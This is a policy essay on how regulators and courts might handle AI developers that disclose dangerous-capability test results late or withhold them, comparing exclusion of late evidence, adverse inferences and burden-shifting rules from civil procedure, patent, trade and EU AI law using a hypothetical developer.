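Article 101 of the AI Act sets no discount for companies that come forward, though the Commission could consider a confession, as it considered Facebook's cooperation in the WhatsApp case. Developers have only a weak reason to confess if they can't predict how much doing so would reduce the fine. Australia plans to protect companies that report on time.

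In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) suggest that policymakers may need separate reporting systems for learning and punishment, such as a voluntary channel modelled on aviation and another channel that can lead to audits. They reviewed systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few serve both purposes, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports. A developer could use the voluntary channel for near misses and for the exploratory tests that a disclosure penalty would discourage. The rules would have to state plainly that a voluntary report does not satisfy a duty to report elsewhere, or a company could avoid a fine by reporting its worst result only through the voluntary channel.

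## Refusing to consider material disclosed late

A company that discloses material late can lose money and also be barred from relying on that material. Courts apply this rule, called exclusion, mostly to litigants who produce a witness or document too late for the other side to respond.

Suppose a company on trial over a dangerous product presents a new laboratory study a week before the hearing. The claimant needs time to read the study, question its author and perhaps hire another scientist to check it. Postponing the trial makes the claimant wait, makes both sides pay their lawyers for longer, and wastes court time other people could have used. Excluding the study is fairer to the claimant. It also protects finality, because a party that could keep adding studies could keep a case open forever. A party that knows its late evidence will be excluded also has a strong reason to send it on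 time.

Excluding late material is not justified when the delay caused no harm. If the other side already had a study from another source, a judge who refused to consider it would only make a wrong decision more likely. Most legal systems therefore allow late material if the party had a good reason for the delay or the delay did no harm, but some allow it more readily than others.

### Federal Rule 37(c)(1)

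In American federal courts, the parties to a civil case must give each other certain information without being asked, such as the names of their expert witnesses and what each will testify about. Under Rule 37(c)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that fails to disclose this information may not use it as evidence before or during the trial "unless the failure was substantially justified or is harmless" (quoted in *Vanderberg v. Petco Animal Supplies Stores, Inc*, a 2018 ruling by the Eighth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court). Exclusion is automatic, so the other side does not have to ask for it. If a party makes a motion, the judge can order a different or additional sanction, such as payment of the other side's costs or telling the jury about the failure.

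A party that discloses material late must prove either that it had a good reason for the delay (justification) or that the delay did no harm (harmlessness), as the District of Idaho noted in a 2016 case. A delay can be harmless even when the excuse for it is poor. In a ruling published by Justia, a judge allowed an expert's late opinion because the defendant had been able to question the expert under oath three weeks after receiving it. The defendant then still had two weeks to gather evidence, enough time to get a reply from its own expert.

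Judges usually work through a list of factors. The Western District of Virginia uses five:

- how far the late evidence surprised the other side;
- whether the other side can still cure the surprise;
- how much the evidence would disrupt the trial;
- the late party's explanation;
- the importance of the evidence.

The Idaho court's list of four factors leaves out importance and includes bad faith instead of the explanation. Leaving out importance may be sensible, because it can favour either side. A decisive study disclosed late harms the other party more than a trivial one, but excluding it is also more likely to produce the wrong result. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware gives more weight to the risk of a wrong result. It treats the exclusion of critical evidence as an "extreme" sanction, normally reserved for wilful deception or flagrant disregard of a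 court order. The District of Delaware relied on that principle in a patent case where exclusion would have removed the defendants' entire challenge to the validity of three of the five patents.

Appeals courts also disagree about whether a judge must exclude evidence when the delay was neither justified nor harmless. According to the Eighth Circuit's survey, several require some sanction under the rule in that situation, while the Second Circuit, which covers New York, lets the judge choose one milder than exclusion.

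Timothy Vanderberg, the claimant in the Eighth Circuit case, lost his whole claim. He was a truck driver who fell while making a delivery to a Petco store in Iowa in 2015, and he sued Petco over injuries to his knee and shoulders. His lawyers gave Petco 573 pages of medical records, including his surgeon's notes, but never named the surgeon as an expert or summarized what he would say. The deadline for both was 31 October 2016. In March 2017, after the period for gathering evidence had closed, Petco asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Vanderberg then relied on the surgeon's notes to show that the fall had caused his injuries.

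The judge excluded the surgeon's opinion. Iowa law required expert evidence of causation because Vanderberg's injuries had several possible causes, so he could not prove his case without the surgeon. The appeals court upheld the decision over a dissent, although it saw no hint of bad faith. It rejected the argument that Petco should have worked out from the records what the surgeon would say. Vanderberg had also never asked the judge for a milder sanction. The Eighth Circuit followed the same reasoning in *Cantrell v. Coloplast* in 2023, when exclusion again ended a claim.

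In 2012, an appeals court reversed a judge's refusal to let the claimants in *ZF Meritor v. Eaton* submit alternative estimates of their losses (FindLaw, *ZF Meritor, LLC. v. Eaton Corp*, 2012). A jury had found that Eaton, a maker of truck transmissions, broke competition law, but the judge rejected the original estimate because the claimants' expert had relied on a business plan he had not checked. The refusal left the claimants with a verdict in their favour but no way to prove their losses.

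The evidence was crucial in both cases and neither party had acted in bad faith, so the cases differed largely in timing. Petco had already filed its motion and the trial was two months away. In *ZF Meritor*, the court had separated damages from liability and had not yet held a trial on damages, so Eaton still had time to answer the new figures.

### From *Mitchell* to *Denton*

English courts have tried a stricter approach and retreated from it. A party that breaks a procedural rule or order may be sanctioned automatically and then has to apply for relief. A&O Shearman's *Relief from Sanctions Under CPR R3.9* quotes the governing rule, under which the court considers "all the circumstances of the case" so that it can deal justly with the application. These include the need to conduct litigation efficiently and at proportionate cost, and the need to enforce compliance.

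In *Mitchell v News Group Newspapers* (2013), the Court of Appeal gave those two considerations paramount importance. Andrew Mitchell, a member of Parliament, was suing the publisher of *The Sun* for libel. His solicitors had to file a costs budget seven days before a hearing but filed it the day before. The judge treated the budget as if it covered only court fees, so Mitchell could not expect to recover most of an estimated £500,000 in costs even if he won. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision. It held that a court should normally refuse relief unless the breach was trivial or the party had a good reason for it, and that pressure of work would rarely be a good reason.

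The *Mitchell* ruling was supposed to make litigation quicker and cheaper, but it led to new disputes. Solicitors Journal's *Denton v White* counts at least five further Court of Appeal decisions that featured *Mitchell* in less than seven months, besides a mass of disputes in lower courts. Judges were imposing severe sanctions for minor breaches. Lawyers stopped co-operating and began to watch for each other's mistakes, which was rational when an opponent's late form could win the case. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal sets out 3-stage test for applications for relief* (2014), critics also thought the triviality test was unjustifiably narrow and in effect limited relief to exceptional cases.

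The Court of Appeal responded in July 2014 with *Denton v TH White*, which decided three appeals together. It called the guidance in *Mitchell* "substantially sound" but restated it as a three-stage test, summarized in the housing charity Shelter's *Denton v White*. The judge first assesses how serious the breach was, then asks why it happened, and then considers any other relevant circumstances. If the breach was not serious or significant, the court will usually grant relief without spending long on the other two stages. If the breach was serious and had no good reason, refusal is no longer almost certain, because the judge must still go through the third stage. Two of the three judges held that efficiency and compliance deserve particular weight at that stage. The third, Lord Justice Jackson, whose review had led to the reforms, would have given them no special weight.

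Fenwick Elliott's *Denton and others v TH White Ltd and another* describes the first appeal, in which a judge had allowed the claimants to serve additional witness statements late. The parties lost a ten-day trial date as a result, and the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, so the claimants could not use the statements. In another of the appeals, *Utilise*, a party had filed its costs budget 45 minutes late and told the court about the outcome of negotiations 13 days late, according to Casemine, a legal database. Two judges had refused relief, but the Court of Appeal granted it. The court also threatened heavy costs orders against parties who unreasonably opposed relief in the hope of a windfall.

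An AI regulator that excluded late material could expect similar trouble. Both sides will spend their time arguing about a form if its arrival 45 minutes late can decide a case worth hundreds of millions of euros.

### Authorities that decide on a file

Judges in civil cases mostly choose between the evidence two parties bring them, but authorities that investigate a matter themselves may be responsible for reaching the right result even if the parties do a poor job.

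Article 114(1) of the European Patent Convention requires the European Patent Office to examine the facts on its own initiative and not to confine itself to what the parties submit. Article 114(2) allows, but does not require, the Office to disregard facts or evidence that the parties did not submit in due time.

Competitors have nine months after the grant of a European patent to oppose it. If an opponent later finds an old article that describes the same invention, officials have to decide whether to consider it. In decision T 1002/92, one of the European Patent Office's Boards of Appeal held that late evidence should be admitted only in exceptional cases, if it appears at first sight highly relevant to whether the patent can be upheld. Officials therefore have to look at the material before deciding to ignore it. The public has an interest in whether the patent is valid, since an invalid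 patent can raise prices. Yet the boards have refused to consider potentially relevant evidence that an opponent had for years and held back without good reason. The boards' procedural rules of 2020 further restrict new material late in an appeal.

If the patent office wrongly excludes late material, a competitor can usually still ask a court to revoke the patent. But nobody could rely on a second authority to catch a biological risk that the AI Office had decided not to consider.

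International trade law gives authorities less freedom to reject late information. Countries may charge an extra duty on goods that foreign companies "dump", or export for less than their normal price at home. The investigating authority sends the exporters long questionnaires. If an exporter does not supply necessary information "within a reasonable period", the authority may decide on the facts available, which can mean replacing the missing information with unfavourable assumptions.

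In an investigation of Japanese steel, the US Department of Commerce rejected figures that two producers, Nippon Steel and NKK, sent after its questionnaire deadline, and used other facts instead. The figures were for converting between two ways of measuring the weight of steel. In the submission published by the WTO, Japan argued that the companies had sent their corrections within a reasonable period and that Commerce had to accept them.

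The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body largely agreed in its report on the case, the WTO's *United States* (2001), which member states adopted that August. It accepted that authorities need deadlines, but held that they may not reject information *merely* because it missed one. A period can still be reasonable after the deadline has passed, and the authority has to consider:

- the nature and quantity of the information;
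- the difficulty the exporter had in obtaining it;
- whether officials can verify it and use it easily;
- whether using it would prejudice other parties;
- whether accepting it would prevent a prompt investigation;
- how many days late it was.

Commerce had not made this assessment, so it had broken the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement. The ruling does not bind AI regulators, but its list of factors would suit them fairly well because it covers whether officials can still use the information as well as who was at fault for the delay. The list has no factor for danger to the public, which hardly arises in a dispute about steel prices.

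### Late material that helps and late material that hurts

Excluding late material penalizes the late party only if the material would have helped it. When a court refuses to hear a claimant's expert, the claimant loses evidence it wanted to use. Excluding the example developer's late test result would not penalize the developer, because it would prefer that nobody used the result.

The developer gave the AI Office its dangerous biological score on 14 May 2027, 60 days late. If officials had to disregard the score because it was late, they could not use it to demand stronger filters or to prove that the developer had released a risky model. The developer would keep whatever it had earned during those 60 days and escape the consequences of the result. Other developers would learn that they could keep a bad score from being used against them by reporting it late.

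Suppose that on 1 September 2027 the Commission sends the developer preliminary findings that its safeguards were inadequate, and allows the minimum of 21 days for a reply, until 22 September. On 6 October the developer sends a study by an outside laboratory, in which the model's filters stopped 194 of 200 attempts to get help with a pathogen. If the Commission would impose a fine of €200 million without the study and €120 million with it, excluding the study would cost the developer €80 million.

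Excluding late evidence has an advantage over a fine when the developer wants to rely on that evidence. The developer has to hand it over, so officials see at once that it is late and can impose the sanction without an investigation. The weakness is that the developer's loss depends on the value of the evidence, not on the seriousness of the delay. A company could lose €80 million for sending a decisive study one day late but nothing for sending a worthless one six months late.

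Exclusion also does not penalise a developer that reports three favourable test runs and leaves out two bad ones, because the developer has already filed all the evidence it wants to use on time.

A rule can avoid rewarding delay by barring only the developer at fault from relying on material it sent late, while still letting officials use it. The table compares that rule with one that excludes late material for everyone. The last row adds a study with mixed results, in which the filters stop novices but fail against trained biologists.

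| Late material | Excluded for everyone | Excluded only for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the danger threshold | The developer gains; officials lose a warning | Officials use the score; exclusion costs the developer nothing |
| Study showing that the filters work | The developer loses its defence; officials may overestimate the risk | The developer loses its defence; officials may still read the study |
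| Study with mixed results | Officials lose a warning; the developer loses a partial defence | Officials use the failures; the developer cannot rely on the successes |

Limiting exclusion to the party at fault removes the reward for sending a bad score late, but the authority still needs a fine or some other sanction to give that party a reason to send it on time.

### Whether a safety regulator may ignore evidence

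Even the narrower rule faces the objection that a safety regulator should never ignore relevant evidence. A score that shows a danger on 1 March still shows it on 14 May. In a civil suit, excluding late evidence usually hurts the party who was late or who chose the lawyer who was. If the AI Office ignored a late warning, the harm would fall on people who had no part in the delay.

The objection also applies to reassuring evidence. If the filters do stop nearly all misuse, officials who refuse to read the study might order the company to withdraw a useful model for no good reason. They might also spend months on this company while a more dangerous model elsewhere gets less attention.

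One reply is that officials may use late material to protect the public but not to benefit the developer. This works well for the dangerous score, because officials can act on it immediately and the developer has no right to have it ignored.

The reply works less well for the mixed study. If officials count the filters' failure to stop trained biologists but disregard their success in stopping novices, they will misjudge who is dangerous and may demand the wrong remedy. American evidence law has a rule against this kind of selective quotation. When one party uses part of a statement, the other can insist on any further part that in fairness should be considered with it. An AI regulator would need a similar rule, at least when it decides what the model can do.

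The reply as it stands fails for the wholly favourable study. Keeping a safe and useful model on the market benefits both the public and the developer, and officials can't give that benefit to one without giving it to the other.

Refusing to consider late material becomes more workable if the authority does so only when deciding how much the company should pay for its past conduct. It may then leave out favourable material that the company could have sent on time, but it still considers everything, however late, when deciding what to do about the model now. In the example, the AI Office would read the laboratory's study and let sales continue if the study was convincing. The Commission would still set the fine at €200 million instead of €120 million, so the developer would lose €80 million without anyone facing a greater risk.

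Even in this version, the Commission argues that the safeguards were inadequate, while the study suggests they were adequate. A fine would be hard to defend if the AI Office's own experts no longer believed in the fault it punished. Excluding the study is easier to defend when it affects only the size of the fine, for example by denying the company credit for safeguards it proved too late. If the study casts doubt on whether there was a breach, the Commission should probably consider it and punish the lateness separately, if it has a legal basis to do so.

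Separating the decisions also weakens the pressure to meet deadlines, because a developer that mainly fears losing sales knows that the AI Office will always read a late study before restricting the model. But if a restriction is already in place, officials can keep it while they check the study. At the €10 million a day in profit assumed earlier, a study that arrives two weeks late would then cost the company up to €140 million in postponed sales, well above the €80 million it would lose if the study were excluded. Officials could therefore make the company bear the cost of its delay without ignoring the study.

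Officials can also give late evidence less weight when they have had no chance to test it. If the laboratory's report arrives the day before a decision without the raw data, they can reasonably say they do not yet believe it. This is a judgment about the report's reliability, which the company can change by supplying the data.

### Where exclusion could arise under the AI laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not appear to contain any rule excluding material disclosed late. The EU's AI Act has no general rule of this kind either, but two EU provisions come close.

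The EU AI Act restricts late arguments about whether a model poses systemic risk. A provider that notifies the Commission of a systemic-risk model may argue at the same time that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. If the Commission has designated a model as having systemic risk, Article 52(5) allows the provider to request reassessment only after at least six months, and only for "new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The provider therefore cannot reopen the question with an argument it already had but failed to raise. The rule bars only arguments in the provider's favour, so it does not stop the Commission from acting on unfavourable information disclosed late.

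The other rule is Article 7(2) of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026. The Commission "shall not be obliged" to take account of information it receives from a provider after the time limit for replying to preliminary findings. This rule is also one-sided. Officials may read or ignore the example developer's late study, and the article does not prevent them from relying on a late score that counts against the company. If they added a new accusation based on that score, they would have to let the company answer it first.

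The regulation does not explain how officials should use this discretion. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar words in trade mark law in *OHIM v Kaul* (2007). It held that an office that "may disregard" late evidence has wide discretion but must give reasons, and has particular grounds for accepting the evidence if it looks relevant and the case is at a stage that allows it. Applying this approach together with the WTO's factors would favour reading the example developer's study, because it is only two weeks late, the laboratory can supply its data, and the Commission may be months from a decision. The answer could change if the company had finished the study in July and held it back until it had seen the Commission's whole case.

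A developer would be safer requesting an extension in time than filing late. Under Article 13 of the regulation, the Commission then considers whether the request is well supported and whether more time would harm the investigation. In the example, a letter on 20 September explaining that the laboratory needed another two weeks might have saved €80 million.

Under Article 9, the Commission may also set a time limit for a company to identify and justify its business secrets. If the company fails to comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This sanction could worry a developer more than exclusion does, because the file might include details of how its model works. However, the regulation contains further safeguards that apply before anyone outside sees those details.

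The Commission can still consider unfavourable information that arrives after it closes a case. It can reopen proceedings if the systemic risks that the model poses in the Union change significantly. For example, if the developer discovered a new way to bypass its filters a year later, officials could use that finding.

A company fined by the Commission can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court. Parties must normally offer their evidence in the first exchange of written arguments and must justify offering it later. In *Knauf Gips v Commission* (2010), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company can contest facts in court even if it did not contest them before the Commission. Any bar on doing so would need a clear basis in law. Article 7(2) allows the Commission not to read late material but does not mention the courts, so if the developer attached the disputed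 study to its first application to the General Court, it could probably still use the study there to seek a lower fine.

The company would have less chance of overturning an order to reduce a risk. When EU judges review the legality of such an order, they generally look at the information available to the Commission when it acted. A study that the company could have supplied then, but did not, is weak evidence that the Commission made a mistake.

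Exclusion is a more familiar risk in American civil suits, and a regulator can be the party asking for it. In its competition case against U.S. Anesthesia Partners, an anaesthesia provider, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objected that one of the company's experts had introduced analyses missing from her written reports. The FTC's *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion to Exclude* (2026) cites a data figure that the agency had never seen. It compares her work with statistical analyses that a Texas court excluded in 2017, although the party offering them had called them a necessary response to criticism. An AI developer's expert who reran a dangerous-capability evaluation shortly before trial could face the same objection.

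California's attorney general would probably sue under SB 53 in a state court, where Rule 37 does not apply. But if a party unreasonably fails to disclose an expert properly, California's own code requires the judge to exclude that expert's opinion, provided the other side objects and has met its own duties. Reed Smith's *California Plaintiff Attempts Expert Ambush* describes a case in which a claimant added an expert late without asking for permission. The court called his lawyer's written explanation "worthless as a piece of evidence" because it contained so much argument and so little fact. An expert's death or serious illness could have justified the delay, but nothing like that had happened.

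These court rules apply to information that one litigant owes another during a lawsuit. They do not enforce the duties in SB 53. If the example developer published its risk summary in California 60 days late and the attorney general sued over the delay, the developer could still use the summary in its defence as long as it gave the attorney general its evidence and named its experts by the court's deadlines. A person injured by the model and suing the developer could likewise demand the dangerous score and use it at trial, however late the public had learned of it.

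## Drawing adverse conclusions from withheld information

An adverse inference is a conclusion that information a party failed to produce would have counted against it. If a developer doesn't show the AI Office a test result, officials can assume that the result was bad and act on that assumption, so the developer gains little by hiding it. Barring a company from using its own late evidence doesn't address this problem, because the company wouldn't want to use a bad result anyway.

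### Why silence can be evidence

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a salesman who has a chart showing that one furnace costs less over its lifetime. A careful buyer would wonder which charts the salesman chose not to show. In 1981, Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, each showed that if disclosure is free and credible, and the buyer knows that the seller has the information, the buyer should assume the worst about anything the seller withholds.

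Suppose a biological-risk test has four equally likely results: the model gives a novice no help, slight help, substantial help or expert-level help with a pathogen. The AI Office then requires safeguards that cost the developer nothing, €40 million, €80 million or €120 million, respectively. If officials don't know the result, they require safeguards that match the average of the results they think possible.

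If every developer stayed silent, each would pay the average for safeguards, €60 million. Developers whose models give no help or slight help would pay less by disclosing, so they disclose. Officials then know that a silent developer's model gives either substantial or expert-level help, and they require €100 million in safeguards. A developer whose model gives substantial help would pay only €80 million by disclosing, so it discloses too. That leaves only developers whose models give expert-level help, who pay €120 million whether they disclose or stay silent.

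The argument needs all its assumptions. The table removes them one at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Who stays silent | Cost of safeguards for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Expert-level help | €120 million |
| Disclosure costs €30 million | Substantial or expert-level help | €100 million |
| Officials draw no conclusion from silence | Substantial or expert-level help | €60 million |
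| Officials think 90% of developers ran the test | Expert-level help; untested | About €102 million |
| Officials think 50% of developers ran the test | Substantial or expert-level help; untested | About €73 million |

Disclosure could cost €30 million if the report revealed a valuable training method to rivals. A developer whose model gives substantial help would then pay €110 million in total if it disclosed and €100 million if it stayed silent, so it would prefer silence. Whether officials can check a developer's claims matters even more. If they cannot, every developer will claim that its model gives no help, and officials will learn nothing from the claims or from silence. Penalties for false reports therefore make an adverse inference more reliable.

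The assumption most likely to fail is that the regulator knows a test took place. When officials think only half of developers ran it, a developer with the worst result pays €73 million instead of €120 million, because officials can't distinguish it from one that never tested. Developers that never tested also pay €73 million, although their models warrant safeguards worth €60 million on average.

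The AI Office can reduce this uncertainty by asking a developer whether it ran the test, since a false answer to a formal request is punishable. A legal duty to run the test also helps, because the developer then needs to explain why the test is missing.

### Lost electronic records

Courts drew adverse conclusions from withheld information long before economists modelled them. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should value it as one of the finest quality.

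American federal courts now apply a narrower rule to electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, quoted in Justia's *MB Realty Group, Inc. et al v. Gaston County Board of Education*, takes a judge through several steps:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it expected or was already in a lawsuit.
2. It lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
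3. Nobody can restore or replace the information.
4. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
5. Only if the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the party.

The fifth step dates from December 2015, when Rule 37(e) was amended. Five federal appeals courts had previously held that negligence could be enough for an adverse conclusion in at least some circumstances, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*. The amendment created what *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement* (Allman, 2024) calls a single, uniform standard, but only for electronic information. A court could still treat the careless loss of a paper laboratory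 notebook more severely than that of a computer file.

Rule 37's drafters wrote in a note, quoted in Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery*, that even gross negligence "does not logically support" the inference that lost information was unfavorable. Someone who loses files by accident may lose helpful ones as easily as harmful ones. Grossman and Milgrom's argument doesn't cover accidental loss either, because it depends on a party choosing to stay silent.

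Intent is hard to prove, but a judge or jury only has to find it more likely than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"). An appeals court held this in 2025 in *Hoffer v. Tellone*, a case covered by Hall Approved, in which a man who accused police officers of excessive force wanted the jury to draw an inference from a missing video of officers using a Taser on him. Judges can also infer intent from conduct. Logikcull, which sells software for searching legal documents, criticizes a court for imposing severe sanctions on a company over behaviour that was merely irresponsible.

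The example developer fits the rule well if a manager removed the 1 March run from the test log, the company expected a lawsuit, and it kept no backup. The company with honest doubts would be safe from an adverse conclusion, even if its server had automatically deleted the log.

Rule 37(e) covers lost information, but a developer that delays usually still has the result. In a lawsuit, the judge can order the company to produce it and, if the company refuses, treat the disputed fact as established. The US Supreme Court approved this sanction in *Insurance Corporation of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982). A group of insurers claimed that a Pennsylvania court had no jurisdiction over them but repeatedly failed to produce documents that would have shown how much business they did there. The judge warned them, then presumed jurisdiction.

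### Anti-dumping duties

Like the AI Office, anti-dumping officials regulate companies that hold nearly all the evidence. American law lets them draw adverse inferences in two steps, without proof of intent.

The statute, 19 U.S.C. 1677e, reproduced in GovInfo's *Determinations on basis of facts available*, allows the Department of Commerce to fill gaps with "facts available" if necessary information is missing, or if a company withholds what officials requested, misses the deadline, obstructs the investigation or supplies figures that officials cannot verify. This first step is neutral, and eCFR's *Determinations on the basis of the facts available* lets officials choose facts unfavourable to the company only if it failed to cooperate "to the best of its ability".

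In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the "best ability" standard requires a company to make its maximum effort, and that carelessness or poor record-keeping is no excuse. The case involved Nippon Steel, whose late weight figures had already led to the WTO ruling against Commerce. The court allowed the adverse inference even though nobody had proved that Nippon Steel meant to hide anything.

The inference is meant to stop a company from doing better by refusing to cooperate than by cooperating, according to the official explanation of the 1994 law, which the Court of International Trade reproduces. That purpose doesn't determine how unfavorable the presumed facts should be. In a 2000 case about the Italian pasta maker De Cecco, the appeals court wanted a reasonably accurate estimate of the true rate, with some increase to deter non-cooperation. Congress loosened that limit in 2015 by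 saying that Commerce need not estimate what the rate would have been if the company had cooperated.

Another dispute over Italian pasta shows how large the difference can be. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Certain Pasta from Italy* (2025), officials examined two exporters, La Molisana and Garofalo, and found both uncooperative. They assigned both a preliminary rate of 91.74%, which they had calculated for another company in an earlier review, and extended it to 11 companies they had not examined. With the general 15% tariff on European goods, the total would have been about 107%.

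*107% tariffs on Italian pasta no longer set to take effect* (Buchwald, 2026) quotes preliminary findings that the two exporters had supplied "incomplete and unreliable" data. A White House spokesman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Arab News, that Commerce had explained the problems and asked again for the data, without success. American officials said the rate would fall to about 7% to 10% if the companies supplied the data, according to Fox Business' *White House disputes reports that Italian pasta could vanish from store shelves*.

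The rates fell. The table lists the preliminary rates, the revised rates from The Straits Times' *Italy says US has sharply cut proposed pasta duties after a review*, and the final rates from the Federal Register (2026).

| Exporter | September 2025 | Around 1 January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Molisana | 91.74% | 2.26% | 2.65% |
| Garofalo | 91.74% | 13.98% | 7.00% |
| The 11 others | 91.74% | 9.09% | 5.21% |

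La Molisana's presumed preliminary rate was almost 35 times its final one. It was a very poor estimate, but it may have worked as an incentive, since a Commerce official said the exporters had later addressed many of the department's concerns. Diplomacy may also have helped, because the Italian government and the European Commission were lobbying against the duties. The exporters never paid the preliminary rate. The final result could still change, because in May 2026 a court stopped customs officials from settling the duties on La Molisana's shipments while litigation continues (CustomsMobile, 2026).

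The 11 other companies had the strongest complaint. Rummo, for example, which exports about €20 million of pasta a year to the United States, faced the same rate as the two examined companies, although Commerce had not accused it of withholding anything. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it presumed that all developers' models were dangerous because two developers submitted information late.

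American courts sometimes overrule Commerce. When China Kingdom, a Chinese crawfish exporter, submitted some information after a deadline, Commerce rejected all its relevant data and assigned it the highest rate in the review, 223.01%. The U.S. Court of International Trade held that Commerce had exceeded its authority and had not supported its decision with the necessary findings.

### Moving the burden of proof

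Lawmakers can also decide in advance who loses if evidence is missing, by assigning the burden of proof. The party with the burden loses whether or not anyone hid anything, so putting it on the party that holds the information gives that party a reason to produce it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires courts to draw an adverse conclusion from withheld evidence in some cases about defective products, including software. An injured claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it could apply to the example developer's product. If the model's instructions led to an injury and the company defied a court order to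 produce the 1 March test, the claimant would not have to prove the defect, but might still have to prove that it caused her injury.

In 2022, the Commission proposed a similar presumption for other AI claims in its AI Liability Directive, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Both rules are meant to help injured people in court, and neither would let the AI Office presume anything about a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

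### Treating the example developer's model as dangerous

A safety regulator could use the same idea earlier, by treating a model as above the danger threshold until complete results arrive. The rule might work like this:

1. The developer's Model Report is due, and required results are missing.
2. The AI Office tells the developer what is missing and gives it five days to respond.
3. If nothing arrives, the safeguards for the next risk tier in the developer's own framework apply.
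4. When complete results arrive, officials classify the model by those results.

Officials should presume the next tier up rather than the worst one imaginable. Presuming the worst would repeat the problem in the pasta case, where the presumption was far from any likely truth.

Suppose the stricter safeguards, such as blocking most biology questions and vetting users, cost the example developer €3 million a day in lost profit. If the developer had reported on time, the safeguards would have applied from the model's release on 15 March. Without the presumption, the 60-day delay saves the developer €180 million. With the presumption, if the AI Office sends its notice on 16 March, the safeguards apply from 21 March and the developer saves only €18 million for the six days.

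A company whose model turned out to be harmless would pay €162 million for the 54 days from 21 March, but could stop paying on any day by sending its results.

The presumption must cost the developer about as much as the bad result would. Suppose a dangerous score would have stopped sales altogether, costing the developer €10 million a day, while the presumed safeguards cost only €3 million a day. The developer would still gain €438 million by delaying, compared with €600 million without the presumption. To remove that gain, the AI Office would have to presume a result bad enough to stop sales, which is much harder to justify when nobody has seen the score.

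The rule also applies only to gaps that officials can see. It would apply immediately to the companies that filed nothing on 15 March, but not to the one that denied the result. It would apply to the company that reported three of its five runs only if the AI Office knew that there were five. Officials could then correctly presume that the other two had crossed the threshold.

### Honest doubt, missing tests and small developers

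Officials would be wrong to conclude that the developer with honest doubts *knew* its model was dangerous, but they would still have some reason to worry about the model.

How strongly a missed deadline suggests that a model is dangerous depends on how often developers of harmless models are late. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models cross a danger threshold, and their developers miss deadlines 60% of the time. If the other developers miss theirs 20% of the time, 60 dangerous models and 180 harmless ones will be overdue. An overdue model then has a 25% chance of being dangerous, up from 10% for any model. If developers of harmless models were late only 2% of the time, the chance would be about 77%. Many clinical-trial sponsors seem to have been late because they were poorly organised, so lateness under AI disclosure laws may also be fairly weak evidence of danger.

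A 25% chance may be enough to require filters for a few weeks, even though it is not enough to declare a model dangerous. The company can also avoid the presumption by sending the score and explaining why it doubts it. "Complete results" should therefore mean everything the developer has, rather than a final answer that might take months to reach.

If the developer never ran the test, there is no hidden score, so it would be wrong to infer one. But if the law required the test, officials can still apply the safeguards because the risk is unknown. This gives the company a reason to test, whereas a fine for hiding results can discourage testing. Suppose a test costs €5 million and has an 80% chance of lifting safeguards that cost €3 million a day. On average, it saves €2.4 million a day and pays for itself in just over two days. The company has less reason to test if a bad score would bring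 something worse than the presumed safeguards, such as a stop to sales.

Officials would have to limit the presumption to tests that the law or the developer's own framework clearly requires. Otherwise, a developer could never finish rebutting presumptions, because anyone can think of another test it has not run.

A developer with an annual profit of €4 million may be unable to afford a €5 million test. Its silence is then almost no evidence about the model, because it would be silent whatever the test would have shown. The presumption could drive a harmless product off the market and leave its customers to larger rivals. But a pathogen is just as dangerous if the model that helped create it came from a small company, so an exemption based on size alone would be hard to defend.

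The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement requires authorities to consider the difficulties small companies have in supplying information and to give them whatever help is practicable. For AI, that help could be a cheaper screening test, with the full test only for models that fail it, or a publicly funded test. A company that can pay for the computing power to train a systemic-risk model can usually pay to test it too, so the AI Office should ask for a developer's financial accounts before accepting that it cannot afford testing.

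### Punishment without proof

Critics object that adverse inferences punish a company for something nobody has proved. Producers and politicians made this complaint about the pasta duties. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, stressed the lack of evidence and called the combined levy "unacceptable".

The usual reply is that the company can rebut the presumption by producing what it has. The insurers in the *Bauxites* case could have handed over their documents, and the pasta makers did get their rates cut within four months. Asking a company to email a favourable result it already has is not much of a burden.

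The reply is much weaker when the company has nothing to send. Honest companies sometimes lose logs, and an outside laboratory may refuse to release its data. A rebuttal may also require the company to prove a negative, such as that its model can't help with a pathogen, and even a hundred failed attempts don't rule out that another would succeed. A fair rule would specify in advance which tests, done in which way, are enough to lift the presumption. It would also set officials a deadline for reading the results, because the safeguards could otherwise continue for months after the company had submitted them.

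The presumption is better suited to justifying precautions than to proving past wrongdoing. Extra filters on a model can be temporary, and they are justified by uncertainty about the risk. A fine for releasing a dangerous model accuses the company of a past wrong, so the Commission should have to prove that the model was dangerous. If the example developer never produced its score, officials could keep the stricter safeguards in place and fine it for failing to provide the score, which they can prove.

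A public announcement could do damage that later results don't undo. Hospitals may cancel contracts if they read that a regulator considers a model a biological risk, even if the regulator meant only that a document was overdue. In that case, "results outstanding" would be a more accurate label.

### What the AI Act and the Code allow

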